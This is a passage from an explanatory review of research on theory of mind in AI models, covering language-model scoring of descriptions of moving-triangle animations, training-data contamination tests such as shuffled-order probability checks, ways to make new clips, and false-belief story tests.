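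The gap has narrowed for simple movements, but these results give no reason to think it has closed. They also can't show why the newer models did badly on the Frith-Happé clips. To find out, researchers could ask the same models which triangle moved first, which was faster and when the distance between them changed. A model that answered correctly but still missed the coaxing would have trouble recognizing intentions. If a model answered incorrectly, its description of the clip would be poor evidence about its theory of mind.

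## Language models given people's descriptions of the animations

A model that reads people's descriptions of an animation doesn't have to see the motion, because the writers have already watched it. Researchers measure how similar the descriptions are in meaning to help them study how people group the animations. They also train language models to score the descriptions as a human rater would.

### Turning descriptions into distances

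*Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes* (Yun and Lu, 2025) used 27 animations of two triangles, each lasting two to six seconds. People had made the animations in a game of charades by moving the triangles on a touchscreen to act out a word such as "hug", "throw" or "ignore".

Viewers often saw something other than the intended word. When 114 students picked the best label for each animation from the list of 27, most animations received several different labels.

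Yun and Lu then asked which animations people see as alike. Seventy students watched three animations at a time and picked the odd one out. Each student judged 45 of the 2,925 possible sets of three from the 27 animations, which gave about 27 judgments for each pair. The distance between two animations is the share of those trials in which a student picked one of the two as the odd one out. If "hug" and "kiss" appeared together in 25 trials and students picked the third animation in 20 of them, the distance between "hug" and "kiss" would be 5/25, or 0.2.

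Yun and Lu next calculated distances from words alone. Another 39 people had written about all 27 animations, and an embedding model turned their words into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Embedding models are related to language models but produce vectors instead of text, and they are trained to give similar vectors to words or sentences with similar meanings.

The version that used only verbs worked like this:

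1. Software picked out the verbs in a description and reduced them to their basic form, so that "hugged" and "hugging" both became "hug".
2. The embedding model turned each verb into a vector of 768 numbers, and the average of these vectors stood for the whole description.
3. For each person, Yun and Lu calculated the distance between the vectors for every pair of animations.
4. They averaged these distances over the 39 people.

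They measured the distance between two vectors by the angle between them. If each vector has a length of 1, the distance is 1 minus the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with "hug" at (0.8, 0.6), "kiss" at (0.6, 0.8) and "escape" at (−0.6, 0.8). The distance from "hug" to "kiss" would be 1 − (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.04, and to "escape" it would be 1 − (−0.48 + 0.48) = 1.

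The 27 animations form 351 pairs, and each pair has one distance from people's judgments and one from the words. The table shows how strongly the two sets of distances correlated, along with results for some alternatives to verbs.

| Source of the distances | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|
| Verbs, or adjectives if there were no verbs | 0.417 |
| Verbs | 0.412 |
| Verbs and adjectives | 0.396 |
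| Whole descriptions | 0.345 |
| Measurements of the movement | 0.338 |
| The words the animators acted out | 0.143 |
| One half of the human judgments against the other | 0.811 |

### Why the verbs did best

Verbs alone did better than whole descriptions, probably because many of the other words were irrelevant to what happened. "The big triangle goes up to the small triangle and hugs it" and "The big triangle goes up to the small triangle and hits it" differ by one word, so an embedding of the whole sentence may put them close together. Embedding only the verbs gives "hug" and "hit" much more weight. Adding adjectives to the verbs barely improved the results.

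Still, a correlation of 0.41 means the verbs account for only about 17 per cent of the variation in people's judgments. The movement measurements explained a different part of it, since their contribution was practically unchanged, at 0.35, after Yun and Lu controlled for all the word-based distances.

Movement may matter more than these figures suggest. People tended to group animations in which the shapes came together, such as "hug" and "approach", and to separate them from animations in which one shape moved away, such as "throw" and "ignore". Yun and Lu described each animation's movement with 13 numbers, including average speed and the average gap between the triangles, but none directly records whether the gap grew or shrank. They also don't mention putting the numbers on a common scale. Without that step, the measurements with the largest values would account for most of the calculated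 difference between animations.

Before writing about an animation, each of the 39 people had to choose a label for it, and they then explained in writing why that label fitted. Someone who has just chosen "hug" will probably use the verb "hug", so the verb distances may largely reflect which labels people chose.

This also affects the comparison with the words the animators acted out, which did worst. Those words reflect what one person meant to convey, whereas the descriptions came from 39 people who watched the animations. Yun and Lu also used a different embedding model for the animators' words. A fairer test would be to embed the labels that the 39 people chose, using the same model as for their descriptions. If the labels did as well as the verbs, the written explanations would have added little.

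Yun and Lu also had GPT-4o label the animations from still frames. It chose "follow", "avoid" and "hug" most often, and they describe its choices as more biased than people's. But GPT-4o gave at most 48 answers, 27 at one frame rate and 21 at a faster one, while the 114 students gave 3,078. One viewer's choices will usually vary less than those of 114 people combined. GPT-4o's instructions also list 31 labels, including "chase" and "play with", although Yun and Lu write in the main text that it had the same 27 as the students. Comparing GPT-4o with individual students who had the same list would show whether its choices were unusually narrow.

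### Descriptions and brain activity

Torabian, Pyles and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Representations of Social Interactivity*, compared descriptions of the 100 TriangleCOPA animations with brain activity. They asked 79 students for keywords that gave the gist of half the animations, then embedded the combined keywords for each one. Another 30 people watched all 100 animations in a brain scanner, and the team tested whether animations with similar keywords produced similar patterns of activity. The keywords helped explain the patterns in many of the brain areas the researchers examined, including parts of the superior temporal sulcus and the temporoparietal junction, which are involved in perceiving and thinking about other people. In several of these areas on the right side of the brain, the distance between the shapes explained more than any other measure. This suggests that people's words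 capture something about how the brain responds to the animations, but it doesn't show that the brain represents them in words. The common keywords included "door" and "box" as well as "arguing" and "hiding", so some of the match could come from what was on screen.

The same research group has given different accounts of what people mostly describe. In 2024, Grossman, Torabian and colleagues reported in *Social and Perceptual Attributions Derived from Moving Shapes* that emotion best explained which animations received similar labels, and that mental states explained much less. The 2025 paper finds that people slightly favoured observable actions and interactions over emotions and mental states. The answer may depend on how researchers group the words. For example, the 2025 paper counts "argue" as an interaction, but the word also suggests anger.

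### TrAIngles

Scoring descriptions by hand takes time and training. For *Theory of Mind Mediates the Association Between Autistic Traits and Social Isolation*, three researchers scored a fifth of the answers to the triangle clips while learning to apply the scales consistently, and two of them then scored the rest. A model that could do this reliably would make much larger studies practical.

In *TrAIngles*, Stagnitto, Gatti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict the score, from 0 to 5, that two human judges would give a written description for intentionality. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The examples here were 10,989 descriptions from 581 Italian speakers aged 8 to 81. The model's scores agreed with the human scores at above 0.80 on four statistics.

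An agreement of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the scores were right. Cohen's kappa, one of the four statistics, allows for the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each decide whether answers mention a mental state. Each marks 80 per cent of them as doing so, and they agree on 90 per cent. If their decisions were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the answers. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

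Basic kappa counts a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 the same as one between 0 and 5. The intraclass correlation accounts for the size of the disagreement. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from disagreement between the scorers. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance, and it works with several scorers or when some scores are missing.

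Spearman's rho only measures whether two scorers put the answers in the same order. If a model scored every answer one point lower than a person did, the two would never give the same score, but rho would still be 1, while kappa would be below zero. High values on all four statistics are therefore better evidence of agreement than a high rho alone.

Human raters agree with each other about this closely. In *Humorous peer play and social understanding in childhood*, two people scored children's answers to five triangle clips, and kappa for the individual clips ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. Their scale had only four levels, which probably made exact agreement easier, but Zunhammer and colleagues' raters agreed about as closely on the full 0 to 5 scale.

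Agreement also stayed above 0.80 within each of five age groups: children, adolescents, young adults, adults and older adults. This matters because if adults generally score higher than children, a model could reach a high correlation over the whole sample by distinguishing adults' answers from children's, even if it ranked answers poorly within each group.

### Whether the test answers were new

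It is less clear how well TrAIngles would do on answers from new people. Neither the conference abstract nor the abstract of the later preprint, *TrAIngles*, explains how the researchers separated test answers from training answers. The conference abstract describes all 10,989 answers as the training set. If the researchers tested the model on answers it had trained on, the reported agreement could be much too high.

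Even with a random split of the answers, most of the 581 participants would have answers in both the training set and the test set, because they gave an average of 19 each. If a participant described every clip as a mother and child, for example, the model would train on that person's way of writing before being tested on it. Putting all of each person's answers in the same set would avoid this problem.

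A search found no journal version of the TrAIngles study. Its results are promising evidence that a model can reproduce one group's scoring of Italian answers, but they don't show how well the model would do with another group's participants and raters.

Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues (2023) separated their training and test data much more clearly in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement*. They trained an automatic scorer on the answers of 1,135 British children and tested it on a second sample of 1,020, where its marks agreed with those of human raters. The children, aged 7 to 13, had explained what characters did in short stories and in silent film clips with human actors, not animated shapes.

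Devine and colleagues also found that children who scored higher tended to get higher ratings for social competence from their teachers, who had no part in scoring the answers. This is better evidence that the scores are valid than agreement with raters alone, because a model could agree perfectly with raters who were measuring the wrong thing. The second sample answered the same questions as the first, so the result doesn't show that the scorer would work on new stories or films.

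*Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading* (Wang, Dsouza and colleagues, 2025) tested larger language models on answers from 1,733 people aged 13 to 30. They read ten true stories and answered a question about each. In one story, a visitor at a theme park is bothered by the noise and embarrassed about covering her ears. An actor playing a ferryman quietly gives her earplugs while staying in character, and the question is why she appreciated that he did so. A correct answer must say that he helped her without drawing attention to her needs, so "It didn't spoil the experience for everyone" is wrong.

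The researchers used 80 per cent of the data for training, 10 per cent for adjusting the models and 10 per cent for the final test. To provide more examples, they had GPT-4o paraphrase answers from the training portion only, so no reworded test answers could enter the training data.

The models marked over 90 per cent of answers correctly on average, compared with about 64 per cent for a program that always chose the more common mark for each of the ten questions. High accuracy was easy to achieve on some questions because most people got them wrong. On the hardest question, only 16 per cent of answers were correct, so a program that marked every answer as incorrect would be right 84 per cent of the time.

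On most of the questions, the models also agreed with the lead human coder more closely than two other trained coders did. This doesn't necessarily make them better judges than people, because the fine-tuned models were trained partly on the lead coder's decisions, which had settled disagreements about the marks in their training data.

High agreement can also come from an easy test, because when nearly every answer is good, two scorers will usually agree even if neither can reliably spot a bad one. In *Large language models for autism*, GPT-4o and human experts scored answers to theory-of-mind tasks similarly, but most of the scores were high. The study concludes that human oversight remains essential.

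### What a scorer has to understand

A model can score descriptions well without being able to interpret the animations. A person who watches the coaxing clip and writes, "The big triangle is persuading the little one to go outside," has already worked out the intention from the movement, so the model only has to score "persuading" as a 5 for intentionality.

The same sentence would get a 5 if the viewer had written it about a random clip, so TrAIngles can give the right score without any information about what happened on screen.

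A program that scores answers using a simple list of verbs might even do quite well, just as verbs were the most useful part of the descriptions for Yun and Lu. It could give 0 for "floating", 2 for "fighting" and 5 for "convincing". Testing it on the same answers would show how much the language model adds. The most useful cases would be answers it scores wrongly, such as "They floated about and weren't trying to convince anyone of anything".

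A model trained on human scores may also learn the shortcut of rewarding length, since longer answers tend to score higher. Researchers could check this by adding a few neutral sentences about the triangles' colours to each answer, which shouldn't change the score.

To score appropriateness, the scorer also has to know what the clip was meant to show. A written script can provide this, as it did for the judge models that scored other models' descriptions in Zhang and colleagues' study. A judge given the line "the big triangle coaxes the little one out" can reject a description of a fight without seeing the clip.

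Wang and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older and smaller language models, which received only the participant's answer, without the story, the question or the marking guide. These models could be right only by learning what correct answers to that question usually look like, because they could not use the story to infer what the visitor felt about the ferryman.

Researchers could test interpretation by giving the judge the video instead of the script. The judge would have to decide from the movement whether "coaxing" or "fighting" was the better description. A judge model reading an AI agent's records has a similar task when it isn't given the agent's goal.

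## Whether models already know the film from their training data

A model could give the usual account of the 1944 film, with its bullying triangle and frightened circle, without using the pictures. People have written about the film for eighty years, and much of that writing is on the web, where AI companies collect training data. Researchers call it training-data contamination when a model's training data contains a test, or text about it, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out.

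### What the training data could contain

The training data could include the film itself, descriptions of its plot, test questions with their answers, or the general finding that people see moving shapes as characters. Each would affect a model's answers differently.

If a vision-language model's training data included the film, the model might recognise it from a few stills. The model could then connect the pictures with what people have written about them, though recognising the film wouldn't by itself explain the movements.

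Accounts of the plot are easy to find. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes the film almost move by move, up to the point where the large triangle breaks through the sides of the rectangle. Heider and Simmel's paper is also free online. UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a web page that compares the 1944 answers with those of students in 2025, lists how often viewers gave each shape certain traits. Nearly all the 1944 viewers saw the big triangle as a bully, and 75 per cent described the circle as frightened, shy or unwilling to fight. A model that repeated those two descriptions would agree with most of these viewers without seeing the film. It would match fewer of them on the little triangle, which 47 per cent called brave and 36 per cent called clever or sly.

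Test questions with marked answers are a more direct problem, because a model could memorise which answer to choose. Chemburkar and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models were trained on the text of all the TriangleCOPA questions, because the developers haven't disclosed the training data.

GPT-4V made 36 errors on the videos, which is weak evidence against simple memorisation. It still received both answers, so it could have picked the one it had memorised. But it might have needed the wording of the question to recall that answer.

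The general finding could also affect how a model describes clips it has never encountered. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which introduces AI researchers to work in the social sciences, describes the experiment and prints a still from the film. A model trained on such accounts might describe any moving triangles as characters because people are known to do so. The 34 viewers who received the open instruction in 1944 couldn't have heard of the result, but psychology students today may well have, so researchers should ask people in a comparison group whether they know the film.

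### Tests on the film itself

A brief search found no published study in which researchers showed a model the 1944 film or asked a model about it. The closest is by Zhang and colleagues, who used the Frith-Happé clips and mention the film only as background. They discuss whether models might recognise kinds of movement without inferring mental states, but they don't list memory of the clips among the models' possible shortcuts or the study's limitations.

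The nine models' descriptions of the mental-state clips mostly fitted them poorly, which gives some reason to doubt that the models were reciting the published plots. A model that recognised a clip and recalled its plot should have done much better. Contamination is a more serious worry when a model does well.

Prior knowledge of these clips may become more of a problem with later models. Zhang and colleagues print a one-sentence plot of the coaxing clip as an example of what the judges received, and they plan to release the scoring scripts and raw outputs. This will let other researchers check the work, but it could also put the answers into those models' training data.

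A simple test would be to stop the 1944 film before the large triangle attacks the walls and ask a model to describe what happened. If the model wrote that the triangle broke the walls, it must have recalled or guessed the ending, because the frames it was given don't show it.

Researchers could also play the film backwards. People's stories varied widely when Heider and Simmel did this, so a model that still described a bully and an escaping couple would probably be repeating descriptions from its training data. Researchers could also keep every movement but replace the triangles and circle with other shapes, such as a star and two squares. If the model's description became much worse, it had probably been relying on the film's familiar appearance. People would have to watch the altered film too, since a big star may look less threatening than a big triangle.

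### Looking for memorised test questions

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) mentions a program that can find even reworded copies of test questions, but it needs access to that data, which companies rarely give outsiders. Companies often try to filter tests out of their training data, but *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out that such filters can have bugs or cover only some tests. Outsiders therefore usually have to look for signs of contamination in the model's output.

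One way to check whether a model already knows a source is to ask the model about it. The *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* describes an attempt to detect contamination in GPT-4 by asking it to fill in a dataset card, a standard summary of what a dataset contains. However, a model might correctly describe TriangleCOPA as 100 questions about two triangles and a circle, each with two possible answers, because it had learned this from a paper about the benchmark without encountering the questions. A wrong answer wouldn't rule out contamination, because a model can learn questions without learning the name of the dataset they belong to. Similarly, a model that names the 1944 film from a still has recognised it, but may not be using memory to describe the plot.

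A stronger sign that a model has seen a test before is that it can complete a question from its opening words. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) treats a model's exact reproduction of items from a dataset as a warning sign that its training data included that part of the dataset. The researchers also tried their method on a version of GPT-3.5 that they knew had been trained on dataset items.

A correct completion is stronger evidence of memorisation when it is harder to guess. In TriangleCOPA's question 83, a circle pushes the small triangle and the big triangle then chases someone. Filling in "the circle" is no evidence of memorisation, because any reader could guess it. If a model were instead given the question and the correct answer, and it supplied the wrong answer, "The big triangle wants to say hello to the circle", it would almost certainly be reproducing the text, because countless other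 wrong answers are possible. It might still have learned the text from the paper by Chemburkar and colleagues, which prints question 83 in full, so a question that no paper quotes would be a better choice.

The question may have been in the model's training data even if the model fails to complete it. The model might have learned the correct answer without retaining the exact wording, or its developers might have trained it not to reproduce long passages.

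### Testing the order of the questions

Oren and colleagues developed a method with a firmer statistical basis. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including a whole file of test questions. If the model was trained on the file, it may have memorised the order of the questions and so assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Otherwise, the published order should be no more probable, provided that the order is arbitrary.

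In the simplest version, a researcher shuffles the questions many times and counts how often a shuffled order is more probable than the published one. If this happens k times in m shuffles, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 1/100, or 0.01. A model that had not seen the published order in training would give a result this extreme only about once in a hundred tests.

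Very small p-values would take a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, they calculate

s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders.

If the model was not trained on the file, s should average about zero across blocks. An average clearly above zero is evidence of contamination. This version can give a very small p-value with far fewer shuffles, because small differences in favor of the published order add up to strong evidence over many blocks.

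To test the method, the researchers trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. Each set appeared between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When the researchers applied it to four publicly available models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

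*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to other models and found more contamination. The test sets it flagged included XCOPA, a translated version of the COPA questions on which TriangleCOPA was modelled. It flagged contamination in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Chemburkar and colleagues tested Gemma Instruct 7B and a Mistral 7B model on TriangleCOPA, so their concern about contamination is reasonable. But a positive result for XCOPA isn't evidence that TriangleCOPA was in either model's training data.

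The method also depends on the published order being arbitrary. If a benchmark puts similar questions next to each other, even a model that wasn't trained on it may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by shuffling the questions before adding them to the training data, but someone testing an existing benchmark can't do that.

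TriangleCOPA would be harder to test because it has only 100 questions, about a tenth as many as most of the sets in that experiment. The method can't be used on the 1944 film, which is a single item with no order to shuffle. The method also requires the probability that the model assigns to a text supplied by the researcher, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Comparing known clips with new ones

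Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing whether a model does worse on clips that it can't have encountered. For example, it might interpret 18 of 20 well-known clips correctly, but only 12 of 20 new clips that the researchers tried to make equally difficult.

The scores are 90 and 60 per cent, a gap of 30 points. With so few clips, the 95 per cent range for the gap runs from about 3 to 53 points. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6.5 per cent of the time if the model were equally good at both sets (p = 0.065). The result is suggestive, but a cautious researcher would want more clips. With 100 of each kind and the same percentages, the range would narrow to about 18 to 41 points.

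Using three times as many clips would be better than showing the model each clip three times. A model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same clip, and the researchers couldn't tell from the extra answers whether they had happened to choose 20 unusually hard clips.

The number of possible answers also matters. If each question had only two, a model that guessed would get at least 12 of the 20 new clips right about a quarter of the time. The results would then be consistent with a model that remembered the old clips and couldn't interpret the new ones at all, but also with one that had some limited ability to interpret them.

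Even a large gap could arise without memory if the new clips were harder. To check this, people who haven't seen either set should take the same test. If they also got 18 and 12 right, the model's lower score on the new clips would be no reason to suspect contamination. If they got 18 right on both sets, memory would be a much more likely explanation for the gap.

### Where new clips can come from

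One source of new films is the Heider-Simmel Interactive Theater, which Gordon and Roemmele built in 2014. It lets users record a film of up to 90 seconds by dragging the two triangles, the circle and the door around the screen. In a trial, 23 high-school students made 43 films and wrote accounts of what happened in 34 of them.

Some of the plots were very different from the one in the 1944 film. In one, the box is a villain that eats the circle and the small triangle, and the big triangle kills the box and rescues them. A model that recited the usual story about a bully would get this wrong. However, a box eating a circle may look just like a circle entering a house, so a viewer could miss the difference without being bad at interpreting movement. The tool asks other users for their own interpretation before showing them the maker's, so researchers could keep only the films whose stories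 most viewers understood. They should also use newly made films, since the older ones have been available to other users for years.

Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021) controlled what their animations showed more tightly. For *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, they asked 51 people to move two triangles on a touchscreen to show mocking, seducing, surprising, following and fighting. The researchers supply the animations on request, so they are less likely to be in training data than clips anyone can download.

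Another 37 people rated how well a selection of these animations showed each of the five words. Accuracy was the rating for the right word minus the average rating for the four wrong ones. It was about 2.5 points higher for following and fighting than for the three mental-state words, so a new set with more mental-state clips than the old one would probably be harder.

Schuster and colleagues also measured jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. When the movement was jerkier, people were less accurate on the mental-state animations but more accurate on the fights. Schuster and colleagues also note that most existing clips come from researchers or graphic designers and cover a narrow range of movement. If a model did worse on these amateur animations than on the Frith-Happé clips, the cause could be rougher movement rather than unfamiliarity. To rule that out, researchers would have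 to match the two sets for jerk as well as for subject.

A simulator could provide many more clips. Ying and colleagues have made the PHASE videos available for download, so they could enter training data, but researchers could generate new ones the same way. The researchers would still know the goals behind the movement, and could check that people found the new videos as easy to interpret as the originals.

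### Using a language model to make the clips

Language models can now write code that animates shapes. In *fog*, Liu and Chilton (2026) describe a system that divides a movement into layers. A verb such as "chase" controls where the shape goes, and an adverb or emotion such as "hesitantly" or "angrily" changes how it moves. For example, fear can make a shape tremble as it runs away.

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write animations for 32 verbs, 12 adverbs and 12 emotions. People then rated from 1 to 5 how well each animation matched its word. When the model could structure the code freely, the average ratings were 4.05 for verbs, 3.56 for emotions and 2.96 for adverbs. When it had to use the system's separate layers, they were 3.20, 3.51 and 3.14. The layers lowered the ratings for verbs, but they make it easier to change one part of a movement without rewriting the rest.

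In fog's "follow" movement, a user can adjust how far behind the other shape the follower stays. To test interpretation, researchers could make a series of clips that differ only in this distance or in speed, and compare the point at which people and models switch from writing "following" to writing "chasing".

But the raters knew the word before they judged the animation, so these ratings don't show that anyone could recognise the movements without help. "Hug" may seem a good match for two touching circles once someone has suggested it. People would need to describe the clips without seeing the words before researchers could use the clips as a test.

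The clips may also be less varied than they seem. Liu and Chilton noticed that when they asked the language model for sadness, the circle always sank in the same way. They suggest that the model may have been drawing on common metaphors. Another model trained on similar text might also associate sinking with sadness, so it could do well on a new clip that followed a familiar formula. Testing models on animations made by people would help check for this.

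Fog also adds a trail behind each moving shape and stretches the shape in the direction it is moving. Both effects would reveal the direction of movement in a single still, whereas the plain triangles in the older clips don't. Researchers would have to turn them off to compare a model's scores on the two sets fairly.

### Familiar patterns in unfamiliar clips

A high score on new clips would be good evidence that a model wasn't just recalling answers to particular clips. The model could still be using patterns it had learned from the old clips or from stories in general.

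Suppose the big triangle is the aggressor in 14 of 20 new films. A model that always blamed it would be right 70 per cent of the time without following the action. If the filmmakers made each of the three shapes the aggressor equally often, the same strategy would be right only a third of the time. They could also include films with no aggressor, for the same reason that the Frith-Happé set includes random clips.

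Learned patterns of movement are harder to rule out. A model may have learned to write "chasing" whenever one shape moves quickly behind another. Zhang and colleagues consider this a shortcut if the model doesn't also infer a mental state. But Heider and Simmel's explanation based on timing suggests that people may recognise a chase partly in the same way. Using a learned pattern is a mistake only when the model applies it where it doesn't fit.

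Researchers could test for this by putting the same movement into different stories. The 1944 film does this with two entries into the house, one of which viewers saw as hiding and the other as pursuit. New films could include an identical few seconds in which a circle enters a box, once after a fight has started outside and once after another shape has gone in. A model that wrote "hiding" both times would be ignoring the earlier events. If it wrote "hiding" for the first and "following" for the second, it would be using those events, although it might have learned from written stories that people who go indoors during a fight are often hiding.

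## Animated shapes compared with false-belief tests

Most research on theory of mind in language models uses written stories instead of animations. Models now pass many versions of the best-known kind, the false-belief test, at adult level. Yet all nine models that described the Frith-Happé triangles in 2026 scored below typical adults on the mental-state clips. These results are compatible because the tests make different demands.

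### What each test asks for

Suppose John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is out, Mary moves the book to a basket. When John comes back, he will look in the box, because he still believes the book is there. In the true-belief control, John stays and watches Mary move the book, so he will look in the basket.

Without the control, a model could pass by always naming the book's original location. It could also pass because it had learned that stories like this usually end with someone looking in the wrong place.

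The reader of this story already knows that John and Mary are people, that John left and that the book moved, and only has to work out what John believes and what he will do. There is one right answer. Someone watching a triangle clip has to decide whether the triangles are agents at all, which movements make up an action and what the action is for. There is usually no single correct description, so "coaxing", "persuading" and "tempting it out" could all earn full marks.

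The tasks also require reasoning in opposite directions. A reader of the false-belief story predicts what John will do from what he saw, while a viewer of the animation infers what a triangle wants from what it does. Many clips don't involve a mistaken belief either. In the coaxing clip, for example, the small triangle is reluctant to go out but has no mistaken belief.

Models recognise persuasion much more easily in words. Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, tested ChatGPT-4 and adults on 13 stories about jokes, lies, persuasion and similar situations. In one, Ms Rossi tells Giuseppe that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. Answering correctly requires recognising that she says this to persuade him. ChatGPT-4 got all 13 stories right. Typical adults averaged 11.52 and autistic adults 9.45, though the model's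 lead over the typical adults was not statistically significant.

An older model did at least as well as typical adults on stories, while newer models did worse than typical adults on triangles. The newer models are generally more capable, so the use of different models in the two tests is unlikely to explain the gap. The kitten story includes Ms Rossi's exact words and mentions that there are kittens to give away, while the coaxing clip shows only two moving triangles.

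### From forty tasks to reasoning models

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started much of the debate about language models with a set of 40 false-belief tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them by hand, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Each task had eight versions: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and a reversed copy of each. A model had to answer all eight correctly to pass. Two OpenAI models from late 2022 and early 2023 passed 20 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent in June 2023, about as many as six-year-old children.

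This standard is strict. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to get each version right, with independent errors, it would have needed to answer about 96 per cent of the versions correctly to pass 75 per cent of the tasks.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider range of tests. It matched or outperformed people on most of them, including false belief and misdirection, but did worse at recognising a faux pas. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) covers statements with several nested mental states, such as what one character thinks another wants a third to believe. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and did better than adults on statements with six mental states.

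Tomer Ullman made the main criticism in 2023. In one of Kosinski's stories, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate. A child who understood why the label was misleading in the original story wouldn't make this mistake.

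*Understanding Large Language Models* offers the defence that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. But text contains many descriptions of people looking through windows and glass jars, so a model could learn from text alone that people can see through transparent things.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models included GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude. They got nearly every answer right on the usual false-belief stories. On the altered stories, Claude got full marks on 10 of 14 questions with reasoning switched on, and earned half the available marks with it switched off.

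In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes a label for it, then reads "nike shoes" on the box. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, since Jake had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find answers it was already capable of finding.

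Nearly every model failed two of the new stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves. Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The intended answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. In its reasoning, Claude called this a classic false-belief task, and it answered that Adu would look on the chest. The other story is similar, but the flower is moved from a transparent bag to an aquarium.

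De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. That may be right, since most of the models passed another story about a see-through box, which included the words "you can see what is inside". But the wording of the flower story may also make it hard. Readers are told that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and they could take the question to be about what he believes as he opens the door. The study has no human answers to these stories, so it is unclear how many people would say "the suitcase".

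A more serious problem appears in results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a reworded set of false-belief stories and their controls. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are early reasoning models.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 | 59.5 |
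| o1-preview | 100 | 36 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |

o1-preview did perfectly on the false-belief stories, but on the controls it often treated characters as mistaken when they weren't. More reasoning made o3-mini much better on the false-belief stories and much worse on the controls, so its average stayed at 64. It seems to have become more likely to assume a false belief without getting better at telling when there was one. The full version of o1, by contrast, improved somewhat on the controls when it reasoned for longer. The random triangle clips are there to catch an error similar to assuming a false belief where there is none.

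### What models pick up from wording

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) looked at how much a model can learn about beliefs from patterns in text. They tested 41 openly available models on 192 short passages, half with a false belief and half with a true one. Each passage ended in an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word, and counted the more probable one as its answer.

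Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether John had seen the book move. The best were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people who each read one passage. Accuracy rose by about eight points for every tenfold increase in model size. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they had no chance to reason before answering.

Both models and people were also more likely to choose the book's original place when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the". People often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be wrong, so the word itself suggests a mistake. This effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, so experience with language could be enough to explain it. But the effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any of the models.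 On this evidence, wording explains only part of how people answer false-belief questions.

Written false-belief tests can include words like "thinks", which hint that a character's beliefs matter. A clip of an animated triangle has no such words, so a model that relies on them would lack that cue.

### Using a belief as well as stating it

The model reads a story as an onlooker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may correctly predict what someone believes but not act on that prediction. Most of the nine models did something similar in the Director Task.

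*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models with games. In one, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that adapts to the player's behaviour. GPT-5's winnings did not differ significantly from people's. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

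The weaker models earned more when they had to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. For example, the average payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would be, so the gain probably didn't come from anticipating the opponent. The instruction may instead have helped by making Gemini less repetitive, since groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more. Researchers therefore need to check a model's predictions before treating a good score in such a game as evidence that it can anticipate its opponent.

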